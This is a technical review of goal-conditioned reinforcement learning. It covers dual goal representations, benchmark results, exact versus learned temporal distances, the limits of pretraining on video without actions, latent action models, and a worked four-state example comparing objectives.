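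Park and colleagues prove that the list is sufficient, meaning that some policy that sees only the current state and φ∨(g) does as well as the best policy that sees the goal itself. The proof assumes discrete states and actions and exact distances, but transitions can be random, with d defined as log V / log γ. For each action, the policy averages γ^d(s′,g) over the possible next states s′, then picks the action with the highest average. It can compute these averages because the list has an entry for every s′, and the action it picks is the best one because γ^d(s′,g) is the optimal value of s′. In cell B, the entry is 2 for the cell to the left and 0 for the cell to the right, so the policy goes right. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but it may still be hard for a network to learn.

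The policy needs the whole list of distances. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a line of integers, where a code contains only the distance from the agent to its goal. That code predicts the value perfectly but does not determine whether the agent should go left or right. The dual list does, because it also includes distances from other positions. If two possible goals are one step to the agent's left and right, the position on its right is 2 steps from the left goal and 0 from the right goal, so the two goals have different lists.

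The second theorem shows that the list ignores noise. It assumes that every observation comes from exactly one underlying state, that only the underlying state and the action affect what happens next, and that the agent succeeds when its underlying state matches the goal's. Two photographs of the same scene then define the same task, so they have the same optimal value from every state and therefore the same list.

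The result depends largely on how success is defined. Hyeon and colleagues prove nearly the opposite for the case where the value is zero only at the exact goal observation. If two goals shared a code that preserved all values, the value at the first goal would be zero for both, so they would have to be the same goal. Such a code must therefore keep every detail, including noise. In practice, Park and colleagues reward the agent for reaching a particular recorded state, which is closer to the exact-observation case when the recordings are noisy. Background motion with its own dynamics is harder still, because in the theorem's model, noise is drawn afresh at every step.

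### The learned version

An agent can't list its distances from every possible joint angle, so Park and colleagues train two encoders whose inner product approximates the goal-conditioned value:

V(s,g) ≈ ψ(s)ᵀφ(g)

"Dual Goal Representations" trains the value function by implicit Q-learning with a penalty of 1 per step. The vector φ(g), usually 256 numbers, then replaces the list of distances to g, because pairing it with any ψ(s) gives the value from s. A second algorithm trains its own policy with φ(g) as the goal and does not use ψ.

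Implicit Q-learning requires recorded actions, but a side experiment in the paper trained the inner product with an action-free loss. With the resulting representations, success was within a point of the main results on four of six tasks and about 10 points lower on the other two, dribbling a ball and moving two cubes. This is encouraging for action-free data, although the policy still learned from actions.

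In the same experiment, Park and colleagues also tried to get a policy directly from ψ(s)ᵀφ(g). On five of the six tasks, this did worse than training a second value function, but it did better in a large ant maze, at 58% against 28%. They suggest that the inner product is too restricted for control, since position is enough to describe a goal in a maze but walking there requires all the joint angles.

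Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Advantage Fields*, found a better way to use it. When the agent moves from s to s′, the value changes by

φ(g)ᵀ( ψ(s′) − ψ(s) )

so φ(g) is the direction in which the features should move. They train a network to predict the discounted change in ψ that each action causes, then favour actions whose change points along φ(g). On nine tasks, this beat learning an inner product for Q(s,a,g) directly, by 7 to 41 percentage points. In the large ant maze it succeeded 93% of the time, with the help of a high-level policy that sets intermediate goals.

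### Results on twenty tasks

Park and colleagues tested the codes on 20 tasks from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated goal-reaching tasks with fixed recordings. Thirteen tasks used exact states and 7 used camera images. The table gives average success rates in percent for three learners: GCIVL, which learns a state value by expectile regression and copies the better recorded actions; contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL); and plain imitation with a flexible policy network.

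| Goal representation | GCIVL, states | CRL, states | Imitation, states | GCIVL, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw goal | 34 | 33 | 20 | 38 |
| Information bottleneck | 35 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| VIP | 9 | 30 | 14 | 12 |
| TRA (contrastive) | 15 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| BYOL-γ (predicts future features) | 19 | 30 | 22 | 13 |
| Dual | 41 | 39 | 23 | 30 |

The information bottleneck compresses the goal while the learner trains. VIP here refers to training with VIP's loss on each task's own recordings and using the features only to describe the goal.

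With exact states, dual codes had the best average for GCIVL and CRL and tied with TRA for imitation. The largest gains were on tasks that involve handling objects. With GCIVL, success rose from 52% to 89% with one cube, from 35% to 60% with two, and from 46% to 72% in a scene with a drawer and a window. Success at dribbling a ball fell from 47% to 31%.

With images, the raw goal did better on average than dual codes, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that dual codes consistently improve performance across all 20 tasks. The raw goal's lead comes from two button puzzles, where raw images scored 22% and 65% and every learned code scored zero. On the other five image tasks, dual codes averaged 42% and raw images 36%. A policy with raw images can stack the current image and the goal image before its first layer, while a goal code requires separate processing. When Park and colleagues processed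 the two raw images separately, success on both puzzles also fell to zero, so the distances probably didn't cause the failures.

Replacing the inner product with a symmetric distance, as in HILP, lowered average success on the state tasks from 42% to 38% but raised success in the drawer-and-window scene from 71% to 82%.

The benefit also depends on the learner. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Transduction with Latent Analogies for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents with and without dual codes on eight object-handling tasks. The codes raised the average success rate of HIQL, a hierarchical method, from 11.0% to 39.3%. But they lowered the average for goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning from 38.6% to 34.1%, because its success rate on one button puzzle dropped from 95% to 42%.

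To test robustness, Park and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the goals at test time on three state-based tasks. Agents with dual codes handled the noise better than agents with raw goals. However, noise in a state vector can shift the target position, so this tests how an agent handles unfamiliar goals more than it tests the theorem. Kim and colleagues also point out that a learned vector may lack the noise invariance of the exact list of distances.

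### Replacing the learned distances with exact ones

Training a dual code also changes the size and scale of the goal input, so better results with dual codes don't show that the distances are responsible. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in mazes, where they could compute the distances from the floor plan. They chose up to 256 landmark states from the recordings and used breadth-first search to find the shortest distance from each landmark to every cell. A goal's code was its list of distances from the landmarks. They then trained the same learners with this list in place of the learned φ(g).

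| Maze | Learner | Learned code | Exact code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | GCIVL | 70.9 | 62.7 | −8.2 (−15.6 to −0.7) |
| Point, large | GCIVL | 46.4 | 46.3 | −0.1 (−10.7 to 10.5) |
| Ant, medium | GCIVL | 76.5 | 68.4 | −8.0 (−17.2 to 1.1) |
| Ant, large | GCIVL | 32.2 | 30.0 | −2.2 (−11.3 to 6.9) |
| Humanoid, medium | GCIVL | 27.8 | 34.2 | 6.4 (1.5 to 11.4) |
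| Point, medium | CRL | 37.8 | 57.4 | 19.5 (5.4 to 33.7) |
| Point, large | CRL | 35.4 | 43.0 | 7.6 (−18.8 to 34.1) |
| Ant, medium | CRL | 94.6 | 92.5 | −2.1 (−13.8 to 9.7) |
| Ant, large | CRL | 82.2 | 80.8 | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.2) |

Six of the nine comparisons show no clear difference, and the other three don't all favour the same code. Over the five GCIVL tasks, average success was 48% with exact distances and 51% with learned ones. Some intervals are wide, so there could be real differences in individual mazes, but there is no sign of a consistent gain from exact distances.

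The distances are also exact only as counts of maze cells. They ignore the time an ant needs to turn around, and every position within a cell has the same code. The learned code could in principle contain such details.

The learned codes might simply have been accurate enough already. To check this, Sakib and colleagues damaged the exact lists by adding random numbers, which they drew once and kept fixed throughout training. They measured the damage by estimating the distance from s to g as the shortest route through any landmark a_i:

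min over i of [ d(a_i,s) + φ_i(g) ]

They then computed the rank correlation between this estimate and the true distance. The heaviest noise on distant entries reduced the correlation for the farthest goals from 1.00 to −0.41, so the list tended to rank those goals in reverse. In the large ant maze, success fell by only 6.4 points with GCIVL and 5.1 with CRL. Across all 16 kinds and levels of damage in that maze, average success stayed within 7.6 points of the undamaged result.

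A large point maze was an exception. With CRL, success fell from 43.0% to between 14.7% and 31.5% after damage to the distant entries. Sakib and colleagues draw no conclusion from this drop because each damaged setting had only two runs and the undamaged runs varied widely, but it is still a reason not to treat the result as universal.

The most extreme test replaced the distances with a fixed list of random numbers for each maze cell. The list identified the goal cell but contained no information about its location. With GCIVL in the large ant maze, success was 31.9%, about the same as with dual codes built from exact or learned distances. Raw goals gave 15.7%. The random and distance-based codes may both help because they make the target cell easy to recognise, while a raw goal also includes 27 numbers about the ant's body.

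Probing the codes would not have revealed any of this. The probe, a small neural network, predicted temporal distance almost perfectly whether it was given the raw goal coordinates, a random projection of them, or the learned code. In a fixed maze, the goal's position determines its distances, so a flexible probe can learn the maze's layout and predict those distances from any input that identifies the position.

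### The same code on the agent's own state

A goal-reaching policy takes the goal and the agent's current state as inputs, and φ(g) changes only the goal input. Sakib and colleagues next attached the random code for the agent's current cell to its observation. In the large ant maze, GCIVL's success rate rose to about 71%, roughly 40 points higher than when they used the random code for the goal.

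This difference is large, but the two changes behind it are not perfectly matched. On the goal side, the random code replaced another list of 256 numbers, while on the state side it was added to a raw observation that had no code. A fairer test of the goal code is to compare it with raw goals, and the random code gained about 16 points over those. The state still matters more in this maze, but the goal code matters too.

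Exact distances were the least useful of the state codes Sakib and colleagues tried, with 64.7% success. Adding strong noise to the distances raised the success rate by 19.8 percentage points. The researchers suggest that exact distances change too smoothly between neighbouring cells, so the network has trouble locating the agent.

Codes for individual cells require a map, so the practical version uses only the agent's coordinates x and y. It projects them onto 128 fixed random directions and adds the sine and cosine of each projection to the observation. For example, a sine wave with a wavelength of eight cells rises from 0 to 0.71 when the agent moves one cell along it, and to 1 after two. With these features and the learned dual goals, success rose from 32.2% to 83.9% in the large ant maze and roughly doubled in the humanoid maze.

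Long waves worked better than short ones, so it seems to help if nearby positions have similar features. Doubling the width of the policy network had no effect, and rescaling the raw coordinates lowered success to 7.1%. These controls rule out simple explanations based on network size or input scale, but Sakib and colleagues say the exact mechanism remains unclear.

The result also changes how to read an earlier experiment by Park and colleagues, which used exact distances in Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button toggles it and its neighbours. An agent given distances from 64 random boards learned faster and more successfully than one given the raw board. Sakib and colleagues describe this as exact distances outperforming learned ones, but the comparison was with raw inputs. The agent also received distances for both its current board and the goal, so some or all of the gain may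 have come from how the current board was represented.

### How far the result reaches

Other results in the same paper show that goal codes can still matter. With the position features in place, learned dual goals scored 12.9 points higher than raw goals in the large ant maze. Exact distances also became useful when Sakib and colleagues let both the policy and the value function use cross-attention, in which the agent's state determines which landmark distances receive the most weight. Success rose from 30.0% to 63.2% with exact distances, but only from 32.2% to 36.1% with learned codes. The policy did not appear to compute shortest routes, since its attention went mainly to landmarks near the goal, but the 27-point gap is still evidence that the quality of the goal code can matter.

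The rise from 32% to 84% also depends on a weakness of GCIVL in one maze. In that maze, CRL already succeeded 82% of the time with learned dual goals, and an exact state code raised its success by about 9 points. Zemtsov and colleagues likewise reached 93% with a different way of choosing actions. The problem therefore seems to be that some learners have difficulty using position, more than that position limits every agent in the maze.

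Dual goal representations helped most on tasks with cubes and drawers, where Sakib and colleagues did not have exact distances. Their changes to the state side suit agents whose location is a pair of coordinates. Cross-attention brought no clear gain in point mazes, where position is already two of the state's four numbers. It also lowered success slightly with one cube and did not help in the drawer-and-window scene. The maze results are therefore not a reason to dismiss the gains on object-handling tasks.

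With images, the agent has no coordinates to expand into waves. An encoder must first infer the position from the picture, and training on temporal distances might help it do so. Sakib and colleagues did not test their position features with images.

The distinction between the two inputs matters even more for reward-specified tasks. Such a task may have no goal state to encode, in which case a better φ(g) has no direct use and any benefit from pre-training has to come through the features of the current state. Park and colleagues' main experiments leave the current-state input unchanged. The maze experiments change it, and a random code worked at least as well there as exact distances, but the agent still had to reach a goal in every task.

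## Background motion and the limits of video without actions

Only the agent moves in the maze experiments, but a home video may also show a television, a pet and traffic outside the window. An encoder trained on such video could learn to track the traffic instead of the person. Misra, Saran and colleagues proved in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that more video without recorded actions can't always solve this problem.

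### When video is enough

Their model has a small, finite set of hidden states s, such as the agent's position and heading, which change with the agent's actions. Each hidden state can produce a huge number of images, but no two states can produce the same image, so a perfect encoder could recover s from any frame.

The images also contain noise. Independent noise is new in every frame, like the grain in a dark photograph, while exogenous noise, such as passing traffic, follows its own dynamics from one frame to the next.

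Pre-training produces an encoder that gives each frame one of N labels. The encoder then stays frozen while a standard algorithm learns the new task from the labels. Misra and colleagues analysed two ways to train the encoder. Forward prediction uses the label to predict the frame k steps later. Temporal contrastive learning classifies pairs of frames as either k steps apart in one video or from different videos.

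With only independent noise, both methods recover the hidden states, up to a renaming. For forward prediction, the chance of mislabelling a frame is at most

( 4S³H² / (η²β) ) · √( ln(|F||Φ|/δ) / n )

Here S is the number of hidden states, H the length of a video and n the number of videos. |F| and |Φ| count the predictors and encoders that training can choose from, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Four times as many videos halve the bound. The practice needed on the later task doesn't grow with |Φ|, which is the benefit of pre-training. The proof treats the videos as independent samples in which each frame reveals its time step, and it assumes that:

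- every reachable state appears in the videos with probability at least η;
- the recorded agent's actions depend on the hidden state and never on the noise;
- the networks can represent the exact solution;
- any two hidden states lead to futures that differ by a margin of at least β.

### Identical videos, different controls

The construction behind the negative result amounts to a row of d lights, each on or off at random. The agent controls one light and acts once, either flipping it or leaving it alone. Every other light flips by itself with probability 1/3. The agent then receives a reward of 1 if its light is on.

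If the recorded agent chose to flip its light one third of the time, its light would behave exactly like the others, so the video would have the same distribution whichever light the agent controls. With two lights, an encoder that keeps only the left one allows a perfect policy if the agent controls that light, but if the agent controls the right one, a policy using this encoder earns 0.5 on average, no better than guessing.

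Recorded actions make it easy to identify the light the agent controls. On average, an uncontrolled light matches the agent's actions by chance on only 5 of 9 steps. With 25 lights, the probability that any uncontrolled light matches every action over 20 steps with recorded actions is about 1 in 5,000.

An encoder trained on video could record the state of all d lights, but it would need 2^d labels. Misra and colleagues prove that an encoder with at most 2^(1/(4ε)−1) labels can leave the agent more than ε short of the best return, regardless of the amount of video or later practice. For ε = 0.01, that is about 17 million labels. A learner that treats each label as a separate state needs experience with all of them. In this sense, learning from video can take exponentially more data than learning from action-labelled trajectories.

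The proof applies to encoders that output discrete labels, but most encoders output vectors. A vector of 25 numbers can store the states of all 25 lights, and a later learner could soon find the right one. The bound also doesn't apply if the encoder keeps training on the task. The result therefore points to a risk for large or fine-tuned networks but doesn't prove that they will fail. An encoder with limited capacity has to leave something out, and nothing in the video favors keeping the part that the agent controls.

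### Diamonds on the screen

Misra and colleagues tested the objectives in a 12 × 12 grid world, where the agent has to reach a key, and in two versions of the shooting game ViZDoom. To add exogenous noise, they drew ten coloured diamonds over the image, each moving along a fixed path. They froze the encoders and trained a policy on each task's reward, with three seeds per setting.

Without the diamonds, forward prediction and contrastive learning both led to successful policies. An autoencoder, which only reconstructs the current frame, worked in ViZDoom but not in the grid. With the diamonds, contrastive learning failed completely. Forward prediction still worked, but much less well in the grid, and it got worse still when the diamonds were larger or more numerous. Diamonds that jumped to random places in every frame, and so were independent noise, did little harm to forward prediction.

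ACRO, the comparison method with access to actions, did best on all the tasks. It trains the encoder to predict the recorded action from a frame's features and a later frame. The diamonds don't help predict the action, so the training objective doesn't reward encoding them.

An example in the paper's appendix explains why contrastive learning is so fragile. The agent's state s and the background ξ are one bit each, and both flip at every step. The ideal contrastive score is then a sum:

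log[ p(s′|s) / p(s′) ] + log[ p(ξ′|ξ) / p(ξ′) ]

For a true pair, both terms are log 2. Features that encode only the background therefore reach the same loss as features that encode only the agent, even if the background fills very little of the image. Taking negatives from the same video helped Ziarko and colleagues with constant scenery, but it would not remove this shortcut, because a moving background differs from frame to frame.

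Forward prediction has to produce the whole image, so the features it favors depend on how many pixels the agent and the background each affect. Suppose one bit describes the agent and another describes the background. Each bit has one pixel that shows it exactly, and ten more pixels each copy one of the two bits with 80% accuracy. Leaving a bit out of the features raises the loss by 0.69, plus 0.193 for every noisy pixel that copies it. If three of the ten noisy pixels copy the background and seven copy the agent, the added loss is 1.27 for features of the agent and 2.04 for features of the background, so forward prediction favors the agent. If seven copy the background and three copy the agent, the two figures swap and it favors the background.

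### Which temporal-distance methods the argument reaches

The lower bound applies to any method that trains a compact encoder on video alone and then freezes it. Single-camera time-contrastive learning, VIP, ICVF, MadDist and the encoder stages of HILP and QRL can all train this way.

ChronoSRL, DTRC, the contrastive critic with φ(s,a) and the main form of dual goal representations use recorded actions, so the bound does not cover them. R3M is a partial exception because its captions add information about which changes matter. The experiments with ICVF and V-PTR kept training the encoder on labelled data, which may be one reason they worked.

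Without actions, a method that looks for the best way to reach each goal can only find the best outcomes in the recordings, which don't show what the agent can control. Suppose a light is off and, in one third of the recordings, comes on at the next and final step. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, expectile regression gives the goal "light on" a value of 0.74 whether or not the agent controls the light. The true value is 0.9 if it does and 0.3 if it does not. A Q-function trained on recorded actions separates the two cases, because flipping the switch and leaving it alone have different values only if the agent controls the light.

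If the goal is a whole frame, even correct values would not make the features ignore the background. Suppose a kitchen clock shows 3:00 in the current frame and 3:10 in the goal frame. No agent can reach that exact frame in less than ten minutes, so the clock alone may determine the temporal distance. An encoder could then predict the distance correctly by reading the clock and ignoring the cook, but its features would not help an agent learn the task. The noise-invariance theorem of Park and colleagues avoids this problem by defining success on the hidden state, which is not labeled in ordinary video.

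Background motion causes a further problem for HILP, whose policy trains on rewards for moving the features in random directions. If some of those directions correspond to passing traffic, the policy receives rewards that it can't influence.

### Adding actions during pre-training

Most of the recent evidence on remedies comes from latent action models, which are designed to infer the missing actions. One network compares two frames and produces a short code for the change, and another uses the code and the earlier frame to predict the later one. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* that a linear version performs principal component analysis on the combined changes in the agent and background. The code therefore keeps whatever varies most. If an arm's movement has a variance of 1 and a passing car's movement has a variance of 4, in separate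 directions, a one-number code records only the car's movement.

*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on four simulated walking and running tasks with moving video backgrounds, a shaking camera and changing colours. An existing model, LAPO, did worse than simply copying the few labelled demonstrations. An improved version, LAOM, reduced a linear probe's error in predicting the true actions from the codes by a factor of eight, but its policies were only slightly better than copying the demonstrations.

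Using the same labels earlier helped much more. Nikulin and colleagues added a loss for predicting the true action during pre-training, with labels on only 2.5% of the data, and downstream performance rose 4.2-fold on average. The resulting policies reached 44% of the score of a policy trained on fully labelled data. All the methods had the same labels, so the gain came from using them before the codes had learned to represent the wrong changes.

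*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation: an action label stays the same when only the background changes. The paper proves for the linear model that codes which accurately predict a target with this property can differ only slightly between backgrounds, at least in the directions used for the prediction.

ACRO predicts actions from pairs of frames, which is a form of inverse dynamics. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses an inverse-dynamics loss to divide a world model's features into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, and reports that the model is more robust with this division than with the loss alone. *HIQL* had suggested such a separation for goal-conditioned values, but *CF-JEPA* applies it to a model that predicts future features, so the separation's effect on temporal distances is still unknown.

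### Getting by without action labels

*Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) makes up for missing action labels by comparing videos of two agents that behave differently in the same environment. If one agent flips the light it controls a third of the time and the other flips it two thirds of the time, only that light behaves differently in the two sets of videos. The paper's algorithm, CRAFT, learns which changes are more typical of each agent, and the paper proves that this recovers the controllable state from a manageable amount of video.

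The proof requires the agents to differ in every hidden state and the background to behave the same way in both datasets. Videos of two people in two different kitchens violate the second condition. Levine and colleagues tested CRAFT only on a toy problem. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) extends the idea from controllable states to actions.

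A user can also point out the agent. In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) draw a box around the agent in the first frame, track it with a segmentation model, and train LAPO to predict only the agent's pixels. On the walking and running tasks with distractors, this raised the average return from 7.6% to 35.8% of the expert's, while LAOM with action labels reached 56.6%. On simulated arm tasks, exact masks from the simulator gave a success rate of 84.3%, compared with 78.1% for action labels.

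The newest method, from *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026), needs neither labels nor masks. It trains a compact state vector to pick out its own frame from nearby frames of the same video. The comparison uses local image features and allows a match anywhere in the frame. A car that has moved to the left still matches, so its movement doesn't help identify the frame, but the bending of a leg does.

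The table compares the methods on Nikulin and colleagues' four tasks. Return is a percentage of the expert's return, with 32 labelled trajectories used to learn how to turn codes into actions. "Pose matches" is how often a frame's nearest neighbour in feature space, chosen from a scene with a different background, had nearly the same pose. The last column is the background's share of the code's response to motion.

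| Method | Return | Pose matches (%) | Background share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 10 | 18 | 76 |
| LAPO with agent masks | 21 | 49 | 19 |
| LAOM | 18 | 40 | 40 |
| LAOM, 32,000 action labels | 27 | 55 | 27 |
| LAOM, 128,000 action labels | 41 | 56 | 25 |
| Xie and colleagues' method | 37 | 63 | 9 |

The new method used no labels in pre-training but came close to LAOM with 128,000 labels, and its features depended less on the background. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the method relies on background objects keeping their appearance while the agent changes shape, whereas in the row of lights everything changes in the same way. A person walking behind a robot also changes shape, so the method could still confuse the person with the robot.

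For a reward-specified task, removing everything the agent can't control can also remove information the reward depends on. In Misra and colleagues' model, the reward depends only on the hidden state and the action, so exogenous noise is irrelevant by definition. But a delivery robot's reward may depend on crossing at green, even though the robot doesn't control the traffic lights. An encoder trained only to predict the robot's actions may discard information about the lights, because the robot's movement between two frames already reveals the action.

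## What each objective captures, shown on one small environment

When two methods give different results on a maze or kitchen task, the cause could be the objective, the network or the data. In an environment with only four states, we can work out by hand what each objective would produce with perfect training.

### Four states and two recordings

The states are A, B, C and D. An agent can move from A to B, B to A, B to C, C to D and D to A. It must move at every step, and every move succeeds, so the only choice is at B. The table gives the temporal distances.

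| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

For three of the six pairs, the number of steps depends on the direction of travel. Going from A to D takes 3 steps, but going back takes 1. Going from B to C takes 1 step, but the return trip takes 3 because it passes through D and A. Likewise, going from C to D takes 1 step and going back takes 3.

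The passive data are two recordings, A B A B C D and D A. Together they contain every possible move, which real recordings usually do not.

### Averages and shortest routes

The first recording visits A 5 steps before it reaches D and again 3 steps before. Ordinary regression on the recorded gaps gives their average, 4, although the trip takes only 3 steps. MadDist divides each error by the gap, which lowers the estimate to 3.53, and its penalty on distances above a recorded gap lowers it further.

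Temporal-difference learning with equal weights gives 5. The agent left B twice, once for A and once for C, so TD learning treats each visit to B as a coin flip and includes routes that loop several times. Without discounting, the distance x from A to D satisfies

x = 1 + 1 + ½·x + ½·1

which gives x = 5. Expectile regression gives more weight to the shorter outcome at B, and the distance from A becomes

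3 + 2(1−τ)/τ

This value is 5 for τ = 0.5, 3.22 for τ = 0.9 and 3.11 for τ = 0.95. Park and colleagues used τ = 0.5 in HILP's reward tests, so the features from those tests correspond to the value of 5.

VIP has trouble with the loop for a different reason. If its training segment is the whole first recording, D is the goal, and the loss penalises every step that does not bring the features about one unit closer to D. That applies to the step from A to B and also to the step from B back to A. If a and b are the distances from A and B to D, avoiding both penalties requires

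a ≥ 1 + 0.98b and b ≥ 1 + 0.98a

Both conditions hold only if a and b are at least 50, the discounted distance to a goal the agent never reaches. The last four frames, A B C D, contain no loop, and the correct discounted distances incur no penalty on that segment. VIP draws its segments at random, so training mixes segments with and without the loop. Ma and colleagues describe their human videos as near-optimal for reaching the last frame, but a clip with such a loop is not near-optimal.

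### Joining the two recordings

The data contain a 2-step route from D to B, although no single recording goes from D to B. The second recording ends with the step from D to A, and the first goes from A to B.

TD learning finds the two-step path from D to B if training sometimes pairs a step from one recording with a goal from the other. With B as the goal, the first recording shows that A is 1 step away, so the step from D to A gives D a distance of 1 + 1 = 2. If every goal came from later in the same recording, D would only have A as a goal, and the network's estimate of the distance from D to B would be an extrapolation. QRL also reaches 2, the largest distance that the two recorded steps allow.

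The exact contrastive solution gives B a probability of zero after D, which amounts to an infinite distance. VIP does a little better because each training example includes a few pairs of frames from other videos. For a clip that ends in B, one such pair can be the step from D to A. If the distance from A to B is 1, the loss penalises any distance from D to B below 1 + 0.98 = 1.98, but nothing pulls that distance down to 2.

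The example makes joining look easier than it is, because both recordings contain exactly the same state A. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) points out that recordings rarely share an identical state in realistic environments. Two camera images of one room are almost never identical, so TD learning can pass a value from one recording to another only if the network gives similar values to similar images.

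Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested joining in a grid world where an agent carries boxes to target positions. In one set-up, the agent trained on moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the board and was tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. The two halves of the test task could join at a familiar arrangement of boxes, as the recordings here join at A. With one box, a TD agent was almost perfect on the test, while two Monte Carlo methods, including contrastive reinforcement learning, did much worse than in training. The TD agent's advantage shrank with more boxes, and with four its success rate on the test was zero. One reason was that agents often carried a box to the final quarter too early, which produced arrangements they had never seen in training.

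In the other set-up, one of three boxes always started on its target during training, but none did in the test. The training trips did not include the first part of the test trip, so there was no shared state at which to join them. Most of the Monte Carlo methods still did nearly as well in the test as in training, and larger value networks narrowed the remaining gap for both kinds of method. The agents collected 500 million steps of their own experience, including actions, and this experience was probably far more varied than a fixed set of videos. Even so, the results suggest that the infinite distance from D to B is too pessimistic for a contrastive method with a large network.

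### One number for two directions

VIP's and HILP's distances are symmetric, so the trips from A to D and from D to A must get the same number. If both trips are equally common in training, squared error settles on the average of 3 and 1, which is 2. HILP's expectile regression with τ = 0.95 and fixed targets gives

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.1

This makes D look like a neighbour of A. The distance between B and D is 2 in both directions, so moving from A to B appears to increase the distance to D from 1.1 to 2. Yet it is the only move available at A, so the shortest route has to start with it. With these distances, VIP's progress reward for the move would be −0.9.

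The 1.1 also applies to the pairs B–C and C–D, and straight-line distances cannot match all the resulting numbers at once. In flat space of any dimension, the sum of the squares of a four-sided figure's diagonals is at most the sum of the squares of its sides. For ABCD, the diagonals give 2² + 2² = 8 and the sides give 1² + 3 × 1.1² = 4.63, so training has to distort some distances further. The plain averages fit in three dimensions, with A and B 1 apart and every other pair 2 apart.

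A quasimetric network can represent the whole table of temporal distances by using the dual goal representations as coordinates. Each goal's coordinates are the distances to it from A, B, C and D, which are [0, 1, 2, 1] for goal A and [3, 2, 1, 0] for goal D. The distance from one state to another is the largest increase in any coordinate. From A to D, the coordinates change by 3, 1, −1 and −1, so the distance is 3. From D to A, they change by −3, −1, 1 and 1, so the distance is 1. The same rule gives 1 from B to C and 3 from C to B.

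QRL recovers these distances only if its limit on each recorded step is exactly 1. Wang and colleagues also analyse a looser limit of 1 + ε, which stretches all distances by about the same factor. With ε = 0.1, the distance from A to D would be 3.3 and the distance back 1.1. The ratio between the two directions stays the same, so an agent that compares routes is unaffected.

### What the agent passes on the way

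An ICVF captures that an agent starting in D and intending to reach B passes through A and avoids C. The distance from D to B, which is 2, is not enough to infer this. The agent is in D at the start, in A after one step and in B after two. With γ = 0.9 and an episode that ends at B, the ICVF's values are 1 for outcome D, 0.9 for A, 0.81 for B and 0 for C.

Ghosh and colleagues use a definition with no such ending. The agent has to move on from B and returns as often as it can by going back and forth between A and B. The table shows how much this changes the values. The last row replaces the intention with the average behaviour in the recordings, which goes from B to A half the time and from B to C the other half.

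| Starting from D | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intends B, episode ends there | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| Intends B, no ending | 4.74 | 4.26 | 0 | 1 |
| Average recorded behaviour | 3.37 | 3.03 | 1.37 | 2.23 |

A model of the average behaviour gives outcome C a value of 1.37 because it predicts that the agent will keep returning to C. A model of intentions can also represent that the agent could easily avoid C, which gives a value of 0. These values are exact, and ICVF's training would only approximate them.

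### A reward that no single goal describes

Suppose a later task gives a reward of 1 for every step in A or B. The best policy is to go back and forth between them, so each state has a value of 1/(1−0.9) = 10. From D the agent needs one step to reach A, so the value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. From C it needs two, so the value is 8.1.

If episodes end at the goal, no single goal produces this behaviour. An agent that starts in D and heads for B collects 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 and stops. Heading for C earns the same, and heading for A earns only 0.9, while the best policy earns 9.

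If the episode never ends, the intention to reach B gives the best policy, and its entries in the table add up to 4.74 + 4.26 = 9. Under this definition, the environment is too small to show the gap in ICVF's proposition. It has a single choice, so there are only two fixed policies, going back and forth or going round the loop. The intentions to reach A or B produce the first, and the intentions to reach C or D produce the second. One of the two is always optimal, so the trained intentions cover every reward. The gap appears only in larger environments, such as the one where a robot had to avoid a puddle.

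HILP can describe this task with a direction. In the three-dimensional map with the averaged distances, this direction runs from the midpoint of C and D to the midpoint of A and B. A and B have the same score along it, and C and D share a lower one. These scores match the reward up to scale and a constant, so a policy trained to stay as far along that direction as possible would move back and forth between A and B. The symmetric distance is not a problem here, because the map only has to separate the rewarded states from the others.

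### How few features are enough

Four features, one per state, can represent any value function in this environment. Fewer are enough if they suit the reward. For example, take the two goal-conditioned values for A and B, using the convention that pays 1 on arrival:

φ(s) = ( 0.9^d(s,A), 0.9^d(s,B) )

This gives (1, 0.9) for A, (0.9, 1) for B, (0.81, 0.729) for C and (0.9, 0.81) for D. Adding each pair and multiplying by 5.26 gives 10, 10, 8.1 and 9, which are the values of the new task. The task's value function is therefore a scaled sum of the value functions of two goals, although no single goal describes the task.

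These two features work for any rewards that the agent can collect only in A and B, including unequal or negative ones. The only path from C and D leads to A, so under these rewards the value of D is 0.9 times that of A, and the value of C is 0.81 times that of A. Both features have the same ratios. A reward in D changes the ratios between the values. If D gives a reward of 1 per step and the other states give none, D has a value of 2.91 and A has a value of 2.12. A combination of the features that fits A would predict only 0.9 × 2.12 = 1.91 for D.

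Pre-training cannot choose its features this way because the reward is not yet known, so it has to keep the features that best preserve the predicted outcomes. Suppose the encoder can store only one number per state, and training compresses the table of outcomes for an agent that goes back and forth. With equal weight on all states, the best single feature is proportional to 1.00, 1.00, 0.82 and 0.91 for A, B, C and D. When the reward is in A and B, a linear fit on this feature gives the four states values of 9.95, 9.93, 8.19 and 9.05, all within 0.1 of the correct values.

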